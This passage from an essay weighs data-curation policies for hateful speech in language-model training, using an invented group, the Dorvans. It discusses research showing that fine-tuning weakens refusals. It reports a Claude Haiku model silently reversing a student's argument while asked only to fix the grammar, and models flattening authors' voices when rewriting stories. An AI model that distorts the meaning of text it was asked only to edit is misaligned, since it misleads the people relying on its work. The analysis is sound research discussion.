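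Its weakness is that other people can undo the correction. In the study by Maini and colleagues, even fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened a model's refusals. A company can prevent such changes if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the parameters. The policy also relies on post-training to cover every situation that matters. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover.

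Developers can combine the approaches. For Beam, Reflection AI removed some kinds of content before pretraining. It then trained a second model specifically on safety principles and merged that model's abilities with those of a more general model.

The five premises support removing only harmful speech. In the best version of this policy, word lists only select pages for review, a careful classifier assesses the writer's stance and any threat, and doubtful pages stay in. This removes thousands of bare insults, which contain almost no reasons, and keeps the accounts of how those insults affected people. Developers could also introduce those accounts later in training. Sam and colleagues had some success introducing rewritten accounts and refusals only after the first fifth of pretraining, although nobody has tried this with original testimony.

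Two objections remain even if the classifier works perfectly. The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that training on some raw abuse makes a model easier to steer away from toxicity. A perfect classifier would also remove the pamphlet that argues for expelling Dorvans. A developer could answer both objections by keeping a small, deliberately chosen sample of harmful speech, including several examples of its most persuasive arguments.

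The fourth policy keeps the content but rewrites or labels it. Maini and colleagues obtained their lowest attack success rate by combining rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons with marks near unsafe passages. Labelling has an advantage when the classifier makes mistakes, because misjudged text such as the mother's testimony stays intact instead of being deleted. But if the developer later steers the model away from anything that resembles marked text, the model may avoid talking about experiences like hers. An ordinary written warning also does little to stop imitation, as Enkhbayar found with flawed code.

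### What rewriting loses

A rewritten testimony is no longer the witness's own account. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories, including oral histories and forum posts. All three used fewer first-person pronouns than the originals, moved the narration from events as the author lived them towards detached reflection, and replaced explicit explanations with abstractions. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone weakened these stylistic changes by only 32%. The rewritten stories stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, so a developer who checked only for lost facts might not notice the difference. A program told to make every sentence safe would probably change more.

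Rewriting can also spoil an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models to edit essays that 86 students had written about self-driving cars. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for such cars. A Claude Haiku model, asked only to correct the grammar, kept the conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

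If a model did this to the anti-Dorvan pamphlet, the next model would learn to rebut an argument that nobody makes and would be poorly prepared for a user who repeats the real one. The believer's own words can also be evidence. Many lynching postcards carried racist verses or captions, which show that the people who made them saw nothing to hide. A gentle explanation that some people in the past lacked respect for others would lose that evidence.

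Developers could reduce these losses by adding an explanation next to the original instead of replacing it. The model would train on both the mother's sentence and a historian's account of what such graffiti meant. This uses more tokens and leaves the insult in the data, so it makes sense for testimony and persuasive propaganda but hardly for yet another copy of a common slogan.

### Two sentences under each policy

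The table uses two of the six sentences about the Dorvans. One is the approving quotation: *My grandfather always said "Dorvans are vermin", and he was right.* The other is the testimony: *They painted "Dorvans are vermin" on our door the week my son was born.* The rewritten versions are invented.

| Policy | Approving quotation | Victim's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both kinds | The model never reads it. | The model never reads it. |
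| Keep both and correct later | The model learns how such a man talks, and post-training teaches it not to talk that way as an assistant. | The model learns what the words did to a family, and post-training can build on that. |
| Remove harmful speech only | The filter removes it if it notices "and he was right". | The filter keeps it if it can recognise a victim's account that contains no word of disapproval. |
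| Rewrite | "Some people repeat insults they heard from relatives. It is wrong to compare people to pests." | "A family found offensive graffiti on their home soon after a baby arrived. Graffiti can make people feel unsafe." |
| Label | The text stays, with a mark that warns of harmful speech. | The text stays without a mark, unless the labelling program mistakes it for abuse. |

Rewriting improves the grandson's remark but damages the mother's testimony. The rewritten remark gives a reason against the insult, while the rewritten testimony leaves out the insult, the Dorvans and the mother herself. Removing both kinds of text has a similar drawback, since little is lost with the remark but a great deal with the testimony. Removing only harmful speech works best for this pair, but it depends on a filter detecting four words in one sentence and the absence of any condemnation in the other.

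### Who sets the labels

Three of these policies require someone to define harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the tools developers build for safety can also be used for censorship. They describe Chinese companies that filter out "problematic" material with keyword lists, and a training dataset that the Communist Party's official newspaper created to reflect approved values. China's regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Party.

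A filter that detects stance would be especially useful to a censor. Ball and Hackemann observe that keyword filters can remove particular events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. A word list that blocks the name of a massacre deletes both the government's account and the survivors'. A classifier that can tell approval from condemnation, as it must to keep the mother's testimony, could delete only the survivors' account.

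The effects can also spread beyond the censor's own models. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that language has already passed through state control. Keeping all the data and relying on post-training doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still chooses which answers to reward. But changes made in post-training are shallower and easier for others to reverse, which helps people resist censorship but also makes abuse harder to prevent.

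Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models and better auditing. An audit of a training filter could be fairly simple. The developer would publish its definition of harm, the rate at which the filter removes mentions of each group, and a random sample of removed pages with dangerous details blacked out. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* also recommends consulting groups about how training data represents them. The people consulted may disagree. The students in that study wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the advertisements treated women as goods, and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Some Dorvans may want every page containing "grusk" removed, while others may want such pages kept so that people know what their neighbours painted on the door.
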